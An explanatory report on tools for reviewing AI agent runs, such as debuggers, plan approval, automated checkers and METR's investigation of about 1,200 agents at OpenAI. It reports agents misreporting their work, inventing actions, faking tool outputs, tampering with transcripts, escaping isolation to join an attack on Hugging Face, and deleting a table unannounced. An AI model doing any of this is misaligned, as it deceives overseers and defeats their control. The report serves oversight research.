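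In the first part of the study, six people looked for errors in two failed runs, one with AGDebugger and one with a reduced version that could not reset messages. They had 15 minutes for each run. With AGDebugger, they read for about ten minutes before first editing a message. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred AGDebugger.

In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors in a failed run and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer, and two of them succeeded. All eight used the full tool, so the study doesn't show how many would have succeeded without it.

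A successful rerun can also mislead, because a language model may act differently each time. If an unchanged run would succeed 30% of the time, one success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit helped. Three successes in a row would be more convincing, because they would happen less than 3% of the time if the edit had no effect.

Researchers have also tried to automate the search for errors. Suh and colleagues mention AgenTracer, which identifies the agent and the step responsible when a team of agents fails. Zhao and colleagues cite TRAIL, a 2025 test in which leading language models located only a small fraction of the errors in raw records. Newer models may do better, but a tool that points to the wrong step could take the user longer than reading the record from the beginning.

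### Plans, approvals and interruptions

A user who is present during the run can prevent some errors instead of finding them later. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that shows its plan before acting and lets the user edit it. The system then reports how many steps of the plan are complete. Its designers suggest that people who have checked a plan can watch the agent less closely.

But a plan leaves many choices open. One person whom Suh and colleagues interviewed had confirmed that an agent followed its plan, then found a coding error that affected the result. The developer in the bookshop example might approve a sensible four-step plan and see "three of four steps complete" just after the agent deleted the table. Neither the plan nor the progress count would show the deletion.

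Requests for approval cover individual actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If the bookshop agent asked 120 times, the request to delete the table would look much like the other 119. The request would stand out if the agent asked only about actions that are hard to undo, provided the system recognised that the deletion was one of them.

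Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code in which new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, this rose to over 40% by the time users had completed 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to 9%.

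Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. They may have learned what to watch for, but a simpler explanation for part of the increase is that users who have turned approval off can't refuse a bad action in advance and can stop it only by interrupting. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that some people may just be changing the default setting to suit themselves. These figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

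A second model can take over some of the checking. AgentGUI includes an automated manager that breaks a task into criteria, looks for evidence that the agent has met each one, and sends the agent back to work if any are unmet. Zhao and colleagues tested this on agents that had to produce 15 files from a simulated patient's records. After one check, completion rose from 44% to 78% for one small model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The test checked only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right.

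### When the agent's report is wrong

The bookshop agent's final message made a false claim about the tests and did not mention the deleted table. Checking each claim against the record would catch the false claim but not the omission, because the message makes no claim about the table. To find what an agent has left out, a program has to search the record independently of the agent's report.

Luo and colleagues give a real example of a false claim. An agent extending a data-conversion library wrote that its new code would still use any conversion functions that developers had added themselves. A reviewing agent tested this with a function that always returned 999, and the new code ignored it and returned 1. The reviewer had a reason to run this test because it had read the agent's message, so even a false statement in a summary can be useful if it helps the reader decide what to verify.

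Six people also used Atlas for their own work for about a week. For one of them, a chat summary suggested that an experiment had run successfully, but the record showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists an investigation of a more extreme problem, the tendency of OpenAI's o3 model to make up actions. A program can detect an invented action fairly easily if the record is complete, because no tool call will match it.

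### How three people investigated 1,200 agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI found a way to exchange messages, although they were meant to be kept apart. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators tried to understand what had happened. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

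The investigators first had to find out how much of the record was missing. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts. They took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts to find which agents had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity, so any summary of them would have left out most of what happened.

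OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators' AI tools found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more.

Next, the investigators ran 12 searches through all the transcripts. In each search, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, then wrote reports. The investigators read parts of these reports and checked selected passages themselves.

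The results depended on the definition of each behaviour. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Transluce tries to reduce this problem in Docent by turning a vague term such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for the model to follow. Users can also label runs themselves and compare the model's judgements with their own.

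The AI analysts made more serious errors too. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. When one agent gave a malicious change a harmless description, the analyst's report did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

METR thinks that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI. The analysts produced well over 1,000 pages, more than the investigators could keep up with. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators had no time to use much of the final analysis.

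GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. Having a different model repeat some of the searches might have exposed errors that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to make.

Agents had faked some of the tool outputs recorded in about 7% of the transcripts. An early search for deception missed this. The investigators discovered it in follow-up work and then searched specifically for tampering. That search found 96 cases but missed several others. All the faked outputs they found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more skilful ones.

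A link from a claim in a summary to a passage in the log is only as reliable as the log. The investigators found no agent that had managed to rewrite its transcript afterwards, but some had altered outputs before the log recorded them. To prevent this, the log would need to record data from a part of the system that the agents cannot reach.
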